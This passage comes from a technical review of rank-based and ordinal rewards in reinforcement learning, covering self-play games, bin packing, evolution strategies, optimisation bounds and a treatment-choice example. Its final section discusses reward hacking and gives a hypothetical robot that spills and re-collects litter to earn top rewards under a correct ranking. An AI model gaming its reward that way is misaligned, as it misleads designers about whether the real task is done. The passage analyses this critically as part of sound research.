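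Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem explains why the program must have such a weight. Any learner that maximises an average reward treats the rewards as utilities. Economists have also studied utilities that come from a comparison group. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, show that choosing the lottery with the highest expected utility is the same as choosing the one most likely to match or beat a random benchmark. The difference in utility between two outcomes is then the probability that the benchmark falls between them.

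For the CDF reward, the benchmark is a game drawn at random from the window. Apart from ties, a program that maximises this reward chooses the move most likely to beat a random one of its own recent games. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that people might similarly judge a gamble against what someone in their situation can usually expect.

This interpretation also helps predict when such a program will be cautious. Someone with a pessimistic benchmark, one with many poor outcomes, gains most by avoiding the worst ones and so avoids risk. Likewise, a program that has recently had many heavy losses would gain more by avoiding another than by turning a small win into a large one. After many large wins, a slightly larger win outranks many recent games, so the program has more reason to gamble for it.

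The equivalence with expected utility requires the benchmark to be independent of the choice, as *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) makes explicit. This holds within one game because the games in the window are already over. Across training, however, the results of the program's choices enter later windows and change its future utilities. The program maximises expected utility at any moment, but its trade-offs may be different a few generations later.

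*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the same point with a result for a different learning method, which is designed to raise the logarithm of the learner's chance of exceeding each of many quality thresholds. The paper proves that giving some thresholds more weight has the same effect as stretching the reward scale around them. Recent games play much the same role in the CDF reward as these thresholds, so a small improvement earns a large reward where recent games are dense.

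This could be a problem in Go, because the CDF reward ranks every win above every loss but gives the boundary between them no special importance. If 4 per cent of recent games ended in the narrowest possible loss, turning that loss into the narrowest win adds 0.04 to the reward. Going from a 5-point win to a 6-point win adds just as much if 4 per cent of games ended in a 5-point win. If recent margins were spread evenly, the reward would rise in a straight line with the score, like the reward used by Leela Zero Score, which lost games by playing for extra points.

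The win bonus could protect wins, but it requires a number set by hand. In the first window above, the program chooses B when α is above about 0.19 and A when it is below. With the value of 0.5 that Schmidt and colleagues used, it would still gamble on the larger win.

### One window for nine starting positions

The opposition game has easy and hard starting positions for each player, yet Schmidt and colleagues compare all games with a single window of recent games. They admit that this may look unprincipled, but argue that the window only has to contain a representative range of outcomes. They found that sharing it did not impede learning.

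Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems*, raise a general objection to pooling past results. Some programs for single-player tasks get +1 for beating a standard based on their past performance and −1 otherwise. If the current problem is harder than usual, even the best possible solution may fall short of that standard and earn −1.

Pirnay and colleagues list the method of Schmidt and colleagues among those with a ±1 reward, but the CDF reward has many levels, so the objection applies less strongly to it. A player in a lost position gets a low reward whatever it does, but the reward is higher if it holds out longer, provided that some recent games ended between the two outcomes. If an unusual starting position leads to outcomes that few other games reach, the best and worst moves may get almost the same reward, which gives the program little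 to learn from. This problem is unlikely to show up with nine similar starting positions on a small board.

The obvious remedy is to compare only results from the same starting point. Pirnay and colleagues have the program play against an earlier version of itself on the same problem. *RankBuffer* (2026) does something similar for language models, ranking new answers against a stored set of earlier answers to the same query. A separate window for each starting position would work in the opposition game, but each would hold only about 14 of the 125 games.

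### Larger games and a video encoder

Schmidt and colleagues named Go as a natural next test because its players would like to win by more points. Since then, nobody appears to have published a test of the CDF reward in Go or any other large board game. The closest Go experiment is Leela Zero Score, for which Pasqualini and colleagues used the raw score difference instead of its rank.

Cohen-Solal (2020), in *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, rewarded quick wins and slow losses in larger games, but with fixed values. This was one of several replacements he tried for the usual reward of +1 or −1. His programs for Hex, on boards of size 11 and 13, surpassed the program that had won the 2018 Computer Olympiad on both sizes. He also changed the search and the training method, so the result is only weak evidence of how much the reward helped.

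The most similar large-scale work is in video compression. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained a program to decide how strongly to compress each frame so that the picture is as good as possible within a file size limit. The program uses MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns for itself how its actions change the situation.

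Mandhane and colleagues first penalized exceeding the limit, using a weight adjusted during training. This approach was hard to tune and did not produce a reasonable solution. No single weight suited all videos and limits, because some videos are much harder to compress than others.

The program then competes against its own past attempts. For each pair of video and size limit, it keeps moving averages of its picture quality and of how far it overshot the limit. If both the new attempt and the average stay within the limit, the program gets +1 for better quality than the average and −1 for worse. Otherwise, it gets +1 for overshooting less than the average and −1 for overshooting more. The size limit therefore takes priority over quality, without a weight to trade one off against the other.

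On 3,062 five-second clips, the program needed 6.28 per cent less data on average than the encoder's standard method for the same picture quality, and it also kept to the limit better. This suggests that comparisons with past performance can work on a practical problem where a single weight fails. But Mandhane and colleagues compare each attempt with one average, while the CDF reward compares it with a whole set of games. Their reward is the same whether the program barely beats the average or beats it easily, so the program learns only to raise its chance of doing better than usual. The program also has no opponent. Their result therefore doesn't test the CDF reward.

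### Settings removed and added

Schmidt and colleagues wanted to remove γ, and they did. Their method needs several other choices:

| Setting | With a weighted reward | With the CDF reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the second objective | Set by hand | None |
| Window of games used for the reward | None | Last five generations |
| Reward for outcomes missing from the window | Given by the formula | Interpolation between recorded outcomes |
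| Relative importance of the network's prediction errors | 20 for moves, 1 for value | 100 for moves, 3 for result, 1 for plies left |
| Win bonus α | None | Optional, 0.5 in the experiment |

The weights on the prediction errors control how much each part of the network's output influences training. Schmidt and colleagues first set them to roughly balance the parts, then tuned them. An outcome head needs one more of these weights than a value head, regardless of the reward. A poor choice could slow learning, but the weights don't determine which outcomes are better.

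The window length affects the trade-off. Schmidt and colleagues set it to the five generations they used to train the network, so they didn't have to search for another value. A short window adapts quickly but depends on a few chance results. In the second window above, the 5 per cent of games between a win by 1 and a win by 20 would be about six out of 125, and four more would change the choice from A to B. A longer window would be steadier but would rank the program against weaker versions of itself.

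If no recent game had a particular outcome, the program interpolates its reward from the nearest recorded outcomes on either side, assuming that all possible outcomes between them are equally far apart. For example, if recent games included wins in 12 and 14 plies but none in 13, a win in 13 would get a reward halfway between the other two. This brings back some of the numerical distance between outcomes that the method was meant to avoid.

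As an extreme example, suppose that a game with margins and no draws has a window of 25 losses by 1 and 100 wins by 20. A win by 1 beats the 25 losses, so its CDF reward is 0.2 by definition, the same as for a win by 20. Move A then has the higher expected reward, 0.18 against 0.16 for B. But no recorded game ended in a win by 1, so the program would interpolate. That outcome is one step of twenty from a loss by 1 to a win by 20, so its reward would be only 0.01. The program would therefore choose B, with an expected reward of 0.16 against 0.009 for A. If just one of the 100 large wins had been a win by 1 instead, the program would choose A.

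Schmidt and colleagues report no experiments with other window lengths or interpolation rules. Such changes might affect only the speed of learning in the opposition game, but they could change what the program learns to do in a game where it still has to gamble.

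## Bin packing and evolution strategies: learning from ranks without an opponent

Schmidt and colleagues compared each game with the program's own recent games. Laterre, Cohen and colleagues had already done this for single-player puzzles in *Ranked Reward* (2018). Their reward is cruder, with only two values, but they did test how its main setting affects learning. Evolution strategies, a much older family of methods, rank a batch of candidate solutions against one another. Mathematicians have proved limits on what such methods can learn from comparisons alone.

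### A pass mark that moves

Self-play gives a program an opponent of its own strength, which it beats about half the time. A program that packs boxes has no opponent, so Laterre and colleagues gave it a score to beat instead. The program stores its scores on the last 250 puzzles and uses the score at a chosen percentile, such as the 75th, as the threshold. A new solution gets a reward of +1 if it scores above the threshold and −1 if it scores below.

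If the score equals the mark, the program gets +1 or −1 at random, except that a perfect solution always gets +1. Without the random choice, a program could keep getting +1 by matching its usual score, and the reward would not push it to improve.

The rest of the method resembles AlphaZero. The program runs 300 simulations of tree search before each move, and its network learns to predict the search's choices and the ranked reward. It solves 50 new puzzles in each iteration, so the stored scores cover the last five iterations. (If the designer drew the percentile at random for every puzzle, the average reward would be the rescaled CDF reward.)

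With only two rewards, the program learns to maximise its chance of passing, and the percentile determines which risks are worth taking. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a safe way of packing always scores 0.90, while a bold one scores 0.97 with probability 0.4 and 0.80 otherwise. The bold way has the lower average, 0.868. If the mark is 0.88, the safe way always passes and the bold way passes 40 per cent of the time. If the mark is 0.95, the safe way never passes, so the program learns the bold one. The mark also rises as the program improves, so the way of packing it learns can change even if the percentile stays fixed.

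### What the percentile did in bin packing

In Laterre and colleagues' version of bin packing, the program places every item in a single box and tries to make the box as small as possible. In two dimensions, the score is the width plus height of an ideal square, divided by the width plus height of the program's box. If the items could fill a 10 by 10 square but the program needs a 10 by 12 rectangle, it scores 20/22, or about 0.91. In three dimensions, surface area replaces width plus height.

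They trained programs on 10-item puzzles with the mark at the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, and another directly on the score. All three ranked programs learned faster and reached higher scores than the unranked one, and the 75th percentile did best. One reason may be that a perfect packing scores only about 0.04 more than the next best, which is easy to miss in the raw score. When the mark lies between the two, their rewards differ by 2.

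A mark at the 50th percentile rewards half of all recent solutions, including many mediocre ones. At the 90th percentile, few solutions pass, so the program gets little positive feedback early in training. Laterre and colleagues also found that more poor packings persisted at this setting, especially in three dimensions.

The results were different when they tested the trained networks without tree search. The table gives average scores on the smallest and largest puzzles.

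| Training reward | 2D, 10 items | 2D, 50 items | 3D, 10 items | 3D, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.762 |
| 50th percentile | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| 75th percentile | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.816 |
| 90th percentile | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.871 | 0.817 |

In two dimensions, the network trained with the 75th percentile did slightly worse than the unranked one at every size. In three dimensions, every ranked network did clearly better than the unranked one. The 50th percentile gave the best or equal best result in seven of the eight tests. A designer who chose the percentile from the training curves would have picked 75 and got a network that did worse on most new puzzles. The small differences in two dimensions could be due to chance, because Laterre and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

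They also compared the full program, with tree search and the 75th percentile, with other methods on 100 puzzles:

- tree search that estimates positions by playing them out at random, with the same 300 simulations per move
- the Lego heuristic, which picks the item that wastes least space and then the placement that keeps the box smallest
- a network trained to imitate known perfect solutions
- Gurobi, a commercial solver, with eight processors and five minutes, about as long as the program took.

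Laterre and colleagues say that their program always did better than these alternatives, but it can't have beaten Gurobi where Gurobi found a perfect packing, which they say it could do with 10 items. They report a lead over Gurobi of more than 6 per cent, rising to 15 per cent on larger puzzles, but they also say that on those puzzles Gurobi sometimes barely found a valid packing and its scores fell to zero. It is safer to conclude that the program scaled better than a solver with a five-minute limit. The program also had up to two days of training beforehand.

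All the puzzles came from cutting up a square or a cube, so a perfect packing always existed. They were also about equally hard, so the objection that Pirnay and colleagues later raised to pooling past results hardly applies here. Laterre and colleagues also had the program play each puzzle several times and compared those attempts, but this made no difference on puzzles this similar.

### How an evolution strategy uses ranks

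An evolution strategy treats the thing it is improving as a black box. It tries a batch of candidates, such as slightly different versions of a neural network, and gives each a score, called its fitness. It then moves towards the better ones and draws a new batch. The method compares candidates only within their batch, so it needs no record of past scores.

Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2014), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, describe the batch with a probability distribution π, whose parameters θ say where the candidates are centred and how widely they spread. To raise the average fitness, the method can estimate the gradient, the direction in which θ should change, from n candidates z₁ to zₙ:

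gradient ≈ (1/n) Σ f(zₖ) ∇ log π(zₖ | θ)

Here f(zₖ) is the fitness of candidate zₖ, and ∇ log π(zₖ | θ) is the direction to move θ to make that candidate more likely in the next batch. Candidates with higher fitness therefore have more influence on the update to θ.

This rule has two weaknesses. As the distribution narrows around a good solution, the steps become larger and can overshoot it. Wierstra and colleagues correct this with the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution, not by how much it changes the numbers in θ. In practice, they multiply the gradient by the inverse of a matrix F, the Fisher information matrix. The other weakness is that a single extreme score can dominate the sum. They therefore replace each fitness with a weight uₖ that depends only on the candidate's rank:

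θ ← θ + η F⁻¹ Σ uₖ ∇ log π(zₖ | θ)

The learning rate η sets the step size. If the distribution is a bell curve of fixed width and θ is its centre, the update becomes much simpler:

θ ← θ + η Σ uₖ (zₖ − θ)

The centre moves towards candidates with positive weights and away from those with negative ones. In the 2011 version of *Natural Evolution Strategies*, the weight of the candidate in place k is

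uₖ = max(0, ln(n/2 + 1) − ln k) / S − 1/n

where S is the sum of the max(0, …) terms over all n places. The next table shows the weights for eight candidates with invented scores. Seven of them score 10 to 16, and the best scores either 17 or 1,000. For comparison, the last two columns give standardised scores, which subtract the batch average from each score and divide by the standard deviation.

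| Place | Rank weight, either case | Standardised, best is 17 | Standardised, best is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.369 | 1.53 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 1.09 | −0.369 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.65 | −0.372 |
| 4 | −0.057 | 0.22 | −0.375 |
| 5 | −0.125 | −0.22 | −0.378 |
| 8 | −0.125 | −1.53 | −0.387 |

Standardising limits the size of the update, but the outlier makes the other seven candidates almost indistinguishable. The outlier doesn't change the rank weights. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) warns that extreme scores can make a search settle too early or become numerically unstable, and reports that rank-based weights worked best on various problems.

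Ranks also protect against changes in the reward scale. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) notes that rank weights stay the same under any order-preserving transformation of the scores. Standardised scores stay the same only if the transformation adds a constant or multiplies by a positive number. Squaring a set of positive scores, for example, changes the standardised values but not the ranks.

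This protection is a drawback when the score of 1,000 comes from a real breakthrough and not from a measurement error, because the method still moves towards it no faster than it would towards a score of 17. Raw scores can also work well when their range is limited. Martin and Sandholm (2024), in *AlphaZeroES*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on single-player tasks with an evolution strategy that used raw score differences. In one task, the program had 50 steps to reach as many of 20 targets as it could. Their programs outscored others that had the same search and network but were trained in AlphaZero's usual way.

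*Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* treats the weights as tunable, but Wierstra and colleagues found that the exact values mattered little as long as they were based on rank and increased with it. *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods* (2019) replaces the "2" in their formula with a hyperparameter and points out that a value of 2 gives everything in the worst half of the batch the same weight.

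### One game or a thousand

An evolution strategy needs only a sorted list of candidates, so a designer could rank them by result first and margin second without choosing γ. But if outcomes involve chance, the trade-off between result and margin depends on what the designer sorts.

Suppose one candidate always plays the first section's move A (a 0.9 chance of winning by 1) and another always plays move B (a 0.8 chance of winning by 20). If each plays one game, B ranks higher whenever it wins, which is 80 per cent of the time. A ranks higher in 18 per cent of cases, and they tie in the other 2 per cent. The search therefore tends to move towards B.

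If each candidate plays 1,000 games and the designer sorts by win rate, using the average margin only to break ties, A will almost certainly rank higher. Both cases rank by result first and margin second, but one compares single games and the other compares averages. The number of games per candidate can therefore determine whether the program gives up wins for points.

### How many bits a ranking carries

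Ranking candidates can provide more information than labeling each one a win or a loss. Eight candidates can finish in 8! = 40,320 different orders, so their ranking carries at most log₂(40,320), or about 15.3 bits. Eight win-or-loss labels have only 2⁸ = 256 combinations, so they carry at most 8 bits.

The comparison depends on how coarse the labels are. With four possible grades, eight labels could carry 16 bits, slightly more than the ranking. Exact scores carry at least as much information as a ranking, because they can be sorted to produce one. Larger batches favour ranking over a fixed set of grades, because a ranking of 64 candidates carries about 4.6 bits per candidate, compared with 1.9 for a ranking of eight.

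A learner may also ignore part of the ranking. The weights in the table distinguish only the top four places, which leaves 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 possibilities, or 10.7 bits. A method that uses only the identity of the best four of the eight, without their order, gets 6.1 bits.

In ranked reward, a label carries 1 bit if half of all solutions pass, 0.81 bits if a quarter pass and 0.47 bits if a tenth pass. The low figure for a tenth fits the slow start at the 90th percentile. But training was faster at the 75th percentile than at the 50th, even though each label carried less information, so the amount of information isn't all that matters. A pass mark near the top separates the best solutions from decent ones, which may be more useful than separating decent ones from bad ones.

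### Limits without noise

Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, used this kind of counting to limit how fast a method can find the best solution. They assume that the best solution could be anywhere in a space of d dimensions and that the method learns about the function only by comparing points. Each comparison has two possible answers, so after n comparisons the method can reach at most 2ⁿ different conclusions. To locate the best solution within a distance ε, it must be able to reach about (1/ε)ᵈ different conclusions, so it needs at least about d log₂(1/ε) comparisons.

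Finding the right one of 1,000 positions in each of 10 dimensions takes at least about 100 comparisons. In d dimensions, each comparison at best multiplies the remaining distance by 2^(−1/d), which is about 0.93 for 10 dimensions and 0.9993 for 1,000. This limit applies even to very simple functions, such as the distance to the best solution.

If trying a candidate takes much longer than comparing scores, the number of candidates matters more than the number of comparisons. A full ranking then has an advantage, because a new candidate's place among all the earlier ones can provide more than one bit of information. Teytaud and Gelly constructed functions on which a method that uses the full ranking beats any method that only selects the best candidates. Their most extreme example is artificial, as they admit, because the ranking of the test points effectively encodes where the solution is.

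The limit doesn't apply to methods that use exact scores, because an exact real number can contain any amount of information. If a designer knows the function is a parabola, three exact values are enough to calculate its lowest point, while comparisons can only keep narrowing the range in which that point lies.

Exact scores don't always make the search easy. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) covers convex functions of d variables, which are bowl-shaped but may have sharp corners, with a limit on how steep they can be. The paper shows that a deterministic method needs at least order d²/log d exact values to get within an error of order 1/√d, which is close to what the best known method uses. With gradients, order d is enough. A method that has exact values can make any comparison itself, so the same lower bound also holds for deterministic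 methods that see only comparisons. Kerger credits the proof to an AI model, GPT 5.6 Sol Pro, and verified it with the proof checker Lean.

### Limits with noise

Noise removes much of the advantage of exact scores. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) compares two ways of searching for the lowest point of a function. One uses the function's values with random noise added, while the other uses comparisons of which of two points is lower, some of which are wrong. The paper assumes that the function is a smooth bowl whose curvature stays between two positive limits.

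The reliability of the answers matters a great deal. Jamieson and colleagues assume that a comparison is correct with probability at least

½ + a · |f(x) − f(y)|^(κ−1)

up to some maximum, where a is a positive constant. If κ is 1, answers are equally reliable however close the two points are. If κ is 2, they approach a coin flip as the difference shrinks, which is what happens when someone compares two values with ordinary bell-curve noise.

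The table gives their results for T queries in d dimensions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Feedback | Lower bound on the error | Error their method achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy values | √(d/T) | d√(d/T) |
| Noisy comparisons, κ = 2 | √(d/T) | d√(d/T) |
| Equally reliable comparisons, κ = 1 | exp(−T/d) | exp(−√(T/d)) |

In the first two rows, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many queries, whether the method uses values or comparisons. Close to the lowest point, the differences between values are much smaller than the noise, so a noisy value gives little information beyond which point seems lower. The method that achieves these errors uses only comparisons. It searches along one dimension at a time and repeats each comparison until the result is known with high confidence. The bounds leave a gap of a factor of d, so the two kinds of feedback may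 still differ by a constant factor or in how they depend on d.

Comparisons can be much better than noisy values if they stay equally reliable as the options get closer, because even the closest cases can then be settled by repeating the question a fixed number of times. Such constant reliability is probably rare in practice. Jamieson and colleagues mention an eye test in which the patient says whether a new lens is better or worse. Most patients would become less sure as the lenses became more alike.

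With noisy gradients, the error on these functions can fall in proportion to 1/T. Under these assumptions, lacking gradients hurts a method more than seeing comparisons instead of noisy values.

### Work since 2025

Jamieson and colleagues analysed comparisons between two points, while many evolution strategies rank a whole batch of points and move towards the best few. *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithms on Smooth Functions* (2025) claims the first explicit bounds on how many queries such a method needs, valid for any finite number of queries. *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm on Stochastic Smooth* (2025) extends the analysis to noisy functions and finds the same query bounds as for methods that use values. This agrees with the earlier result that values lose much of their advantage under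 noise.

Comparisons can also be enough for problems made of yes-or-no choices, such as which items to include in a set. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025) covers problems in which the score is the sum of the chosen items' hidden values. With n items, about n² log² n comparisons provide enough information to find the best permitted set, but computing it from the results could still take exponential time.

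Evolution strategies have also been used to train language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) report the first successful use of an evolution strategy to adjust all the parameters of multi-billion-parameter models. Not all of this work uses ranks. *EA4LLM* (2025) offers a choice between rank weights and standardised scores, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses standardised scores.

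## The medical treatment problem: choosing between risks when outcomes are only ranked

A treatment may cure a patient, leave them unchanged or kill them. These outcomes are easy to rank, but a program that averages rewards also needs a number for each. Suppose a cure is worth 1, no change 0.9 and a death 0. Compared with no change, a cure gains 0.1 and a death loses 0.9, so the program accepts any treatment that cures more than nine patients for each one it kills. Different numbers would change this ratio, but any numbers that preserve the ranking imply that enough cures outweigh a death.

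Joppen and Fürnkranz use this example to argue for learners that see only the order. Three outcomes are the fewest that cause the difficulty. Weng (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, proves that if a reward is always either zero or one other value, the size of that value has no effect on the best policy, only its sign. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and action.)

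Joppen and Fürnkranz write that an ordering lets the designer rank the three outcomes "without an implicit trade-off". Their learners do work without the designer's numbers, but each still needs a rule for comparing lotteries, and that rule introduces its own trade-off.

### Counting wins instead of averaging

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search scores an action by the average reward of the continuations it has simulated. Ordinal Monte Carlo tree search (O-MCTS) instead keeps a record of the outcomes each action has led to, and estimates how often one action does better than another:

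P(a beats b) = P(a's outcome is better) + ½ P(the two outcomes are equal)

An action's score is the average of this probability over all the other available actions. Joppen and Fürnkranz call it the Borda score, after a voting method. The search then adds the usual bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The score resembles the CDF reward in the opposition game, but it compares an outcome with the outcomes of the other actions instead of with those of the program's recent games.

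The first version of the paper by Joppen and Fürnkranz has an example in which the two methods rank two actions differently. Action a has led to rewards of 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and action b to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. The averages are 0.4 and 0.3, so ordinary tree search rates a higher. But b has the higher reward in six of the nine possible pairings, so O-MCTS rates b higher.

Joppen and Fürnkranz wanted to fix what other researchers had called cowardly play. In a platform game, a character has to jump over deadly gaps to make progress. A few simulated deaths can pull the average for jumping below the average for standing still, and the character never moves. O-MCTS jumps if jumping turns out better than standing still more often than it turns out worse. This makes it bolder than averaging when the risk is a rare disaster, but more cautious when the attraction is a rare large gain, as with action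 a. Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge that averaging sometimes makes the right choice when O-MCTS doesn't.

### Seven video games

Joppen and Fürnkranz tested O-MCTS on seven simple video games where the program should put winning ahead of scoring points. Ordinary tree search needs a single number that combines the two goals, so they gave it a reward between 0 and ⅓ for a loss, between ⅓ and ⅔ for an unfinished game and between ⅔ and 1 for a win, depending on the score. Going from the lowest score to the highest is therefore worth half as much as turning a loss into a win at the same score.

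Each program had a budget of 250, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 calls to the game simulator. Joppen and Fürnkranz tried 36 settings per algorithm, played 40 games with each, and reported the best setting for each game and budget. The table averages their figures over the four budgets.

| Game | Wins, O-MCTS | Wins, ordinary search | Score, O-MCTS | Score, ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaws | 90.6% | 92.5% | 1,009 | 953 |
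| Surround | 100% | 100% | 83.1 | 69.6 |
| Aliens | 100% | 100% | 79.5 | 78.6 |
| Chase | 60.6% | 51.9% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Boulderchase | 50.0% | 44.4% | 23.0 | 20.3 |
| Whackamole | 99.4% | 100% | 62.7 | 45.5 |
| Zelda | 73.8% | 75.6% | 8.5 | 7.7 |

O-MCTS had the best average rank of the five programs Joppen and Fürnkranz compared, 1.6 against 2.5 for ordinary search, and the difference was statistically significant. They conclude that it achieved higher win rates and higher scores, but the evidence for higher scores is much stronger. Over the 28 combinations of game and budget, O-MCTS won more often than ordinary search in seven, less often in six and equally often in 15. It had the higher score in all 15 ties, which accounts for much of its better rank. Joppen and Fürnkranz also acknowledge that a different reward might have helped ordinary search.

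The budgets count simulator calls, not time. Updating a Borda score took 3 to 20 times as long as updating an average, and this time grows with the number of distinct outcomes. When scores are noisy, almost every outcome is new. Joppen, Strübig and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation*, therefore group neighbouring outcomes into buckets and treat outcomes in the same bucket as ties. They report that bucketing outperforms ordinary search when scores are noisy. It needs three more settings: the starting number of buckets, how fast that number grows, and how many recent values each bucket stores.

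### What the pairwise rule accepts

If a treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and kills the other 40 per cent, its outcome is better than leaving patients unchanged in 60 per cent of pairings and worse in 40 per cent, so the pairwise rule recommends it. The rule would recommend it however bad death was, because it uses only the order of the outcomes and not how much worse one is than another.

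When the alternative is to leave patients unchanged, the rule accepts a treatment if it cures more people than it kills. A designer could get the same behaviour by assigning rewards of 1 to a cure, ½ to no change and 0 to death, so that one cure offsets one death. The rule fixes a trade-off that the designer would otherwise choose, and few doctors would accept one death for each cure.

The rule also favors move B from the first section over move A, by 0.80 to 0.18, although B wins the game less often. An evolution strategy that compares single games does the same.

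Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge that O-UCB, the version of their method for a single repeated choice, would accept a treatment that killed 49 per cent of patients and helped the rest. They consider this understandable for an algorithm that has no measure of the distance between outcomes. However, this result is hard to reconcile with their claim that an ordering avoids the trade-off.

### HO-UCB: deaths first

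The proposed remedy is Hierarchical Ordinal UCB (HO-UCB). UCB stands for upper confidence bound, the usual way to give rarely tried actions a bonus. The designer groups the outcomes into levels of priority. In the treatment problem, the first level distinguishes only "dead" from "not dead", and the second uses the full ranking.

At the first level, HO-UCB finds the treatment with the best Borda score and compares every other treatment with it using the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one set of results tends to be better than another. It drops any treatment that does significantly worse. If more than one treatment remains, it repeats the process at the second level.

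Joppen and Fürnkranz tested it on four simulated treatments. Death scored 0 and full health 1.

- The first treatment gives full health to 80 per cent of patients and kills 20 per cent.
- The second gives full health to 20 per cent and kills 80 per cent.
- The third is no treatment, with a certain score of 0.6.
- The fourth is a mild treatment, with a certain score of 0.7.

Each algorithm treated 500 patients, and the results are averages over 20 runs. The middle columns use the exploration setting at which ordinary UCB and O-UCB produced their highest well-being.

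| Algorithm | Average well-being | Deaths | Fewest deaths at any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, which averages scores | 0.780 | 80.5 | 42.4 |
| O-UCB | 0.784 | 84.5 | 39.8 |
| HO-UCB | 0.699 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

HO-UCB settles on the mild treatment and causes very few deaths, though the number rises to 33 at the highest exploration setting. O-UCB, which has no priority levels, causes about as many deaths as UCB.

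The comparison with UCB is less telling than it looks, because for these four treatments, scoring death as −1 would have been enough to make UCB prefer the mild treatment. The mild treatment would average 0.7 and the risky one 0.6. Joppen and Fürnkranz say that no numerical score can represent the goal of minimising deaths first. That is true across all possible treatments, for the same reason that no weight can represent "result first, margin second".

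Once it has enough data, HO-UCB rejects the treatment that cures 60 per cent of patients and kills 40 per cent. It does not treat one cure as making up for one death, because the designer has added a rule that no number of cures can do so. With unlimited data, it would also reject a treatment that cured 999 patients in 1,000 and killed one.

With limited data, the significance test allows some deaths. Suppose 100 patients have had each of two treatments, and none died on the first. Under Joppen and Fürnkranz's formula, with their critical value of 0.65, the second treatment still passes if five patients died on it. With 1.645, the critical value of a conventional 5 per cent test, it passes even if 13 died. At 0.65, the test would need roughly 280,000 patients on each treatment to detect one death in 1,000. The number of deaths that HO-UCB allows in exchange for better health therefore depends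 on the critical value, which the designer sets by hand, and on how many patients it has already treated.

### Ordinal rewards over many steps

The treatment problem involves one choice and one outcome, but many tasks give a reward at every step. Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, adapted a standard method, Q-learning, to such tasks. Q-learning estimates the total future reward of every action in every state and picks the action with the highest estimate. The ordinal version cannot add rewards, so it counts them. For each action it keeps a list D of how many rewards of each rank it expects, with later ones counting for less. After a reward of rank i, it updates the list:

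D ← D + α(eᵢ + δD′ − D)

Here eᵢ is a list with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, and D′ is the list for the best action in the new state. The learning rate α was 0.1, and the discount factor δ, which makes later rewards count less, was 0.9. The program divides each list by its total to get each rank's share, then uses the pairwise rule to compare the actions.

The rule therefore compares single rewards drawn from two possible futures, not the futures as wholes. Dividing by the total also discards the number of rewards, so a future containing only one top reward counts the same as a future containing only ten top rewards.

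For larger problems, Zap and colleagues gave each action its own neural network to predict the list. They tested both versions on CartPole, where the program balances a pole on a moving cart, and Acrobot, where it swings a jointed arm up to a target height. For comparison, they trained ordinary learners on the original rewards and on rewards altered by subtracting the lowest reward and then dividing by 100.

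With neural networks, the ordinal learner and the standard learner both scored close to 150 on CartPole after 160 episodes, while the standard learner with altered rewards stayed below 100. After 1,000 episodes, all three did about equally well. On Acrobot, the standard learner was ahead after 160 episodes. After 1,000 episodes, it and the ordinal learner both succeeded almost every time, while the learner with altered rewards succeeded 60 per cent of the time. The ordinal learner took about twice as long to train on Acrobot, 13 hours instead of six and a half.

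Zap and colleagues conclude that ordinal rewards do about as well as carefully designed numbers and better than badly designed ones. The evidence for the second claim comes from a single bad design, which did more than shrink the rewards. In Acrobot, each step normally gives a reward of −1 until the arm reaches its target. The altered version removed this direct penalty for delay and gave only 0.01 for success. Weng notes in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* that adding the same constant to every reward can change which policy is best if episodes can end early.

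Zap and colleagues also assume that every action has one certain result, so their tests, like the opposition game, provide little evidence of how a program would treat patients when the outcome is uncertain.

### Whether an ordering makes reward hacking easier to fix

Reward hacking means earning high rewards in a way the designer did not intend. Zap and colleagues argue that ordinal rewards make reward hacking easier to fix, because a program can exploit only mistakes in the ranking, and a ranking is easier to correct than a set of numbers.

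The second part of the argument is reasonable. To check a ranking of ten rewards, a person only has to say which is better in each of the nine neighbouring pairs, and this is much easier than finding the right ten numbers.

The first part is wrong, because a program can exploit a ranking even when the ranking is correct. In a hypothetical example, two cleaning robots have rewards that rank picking up litter above an uneventful step. One robot cleans the room and then waits, so 5 per cent of its steps earn the top reward. The other keeps emptying its bin and picking the litter up again, so half of its steps earn the top reward. Under the pairwise rule, the second robot wins with a probability of about 0.73.

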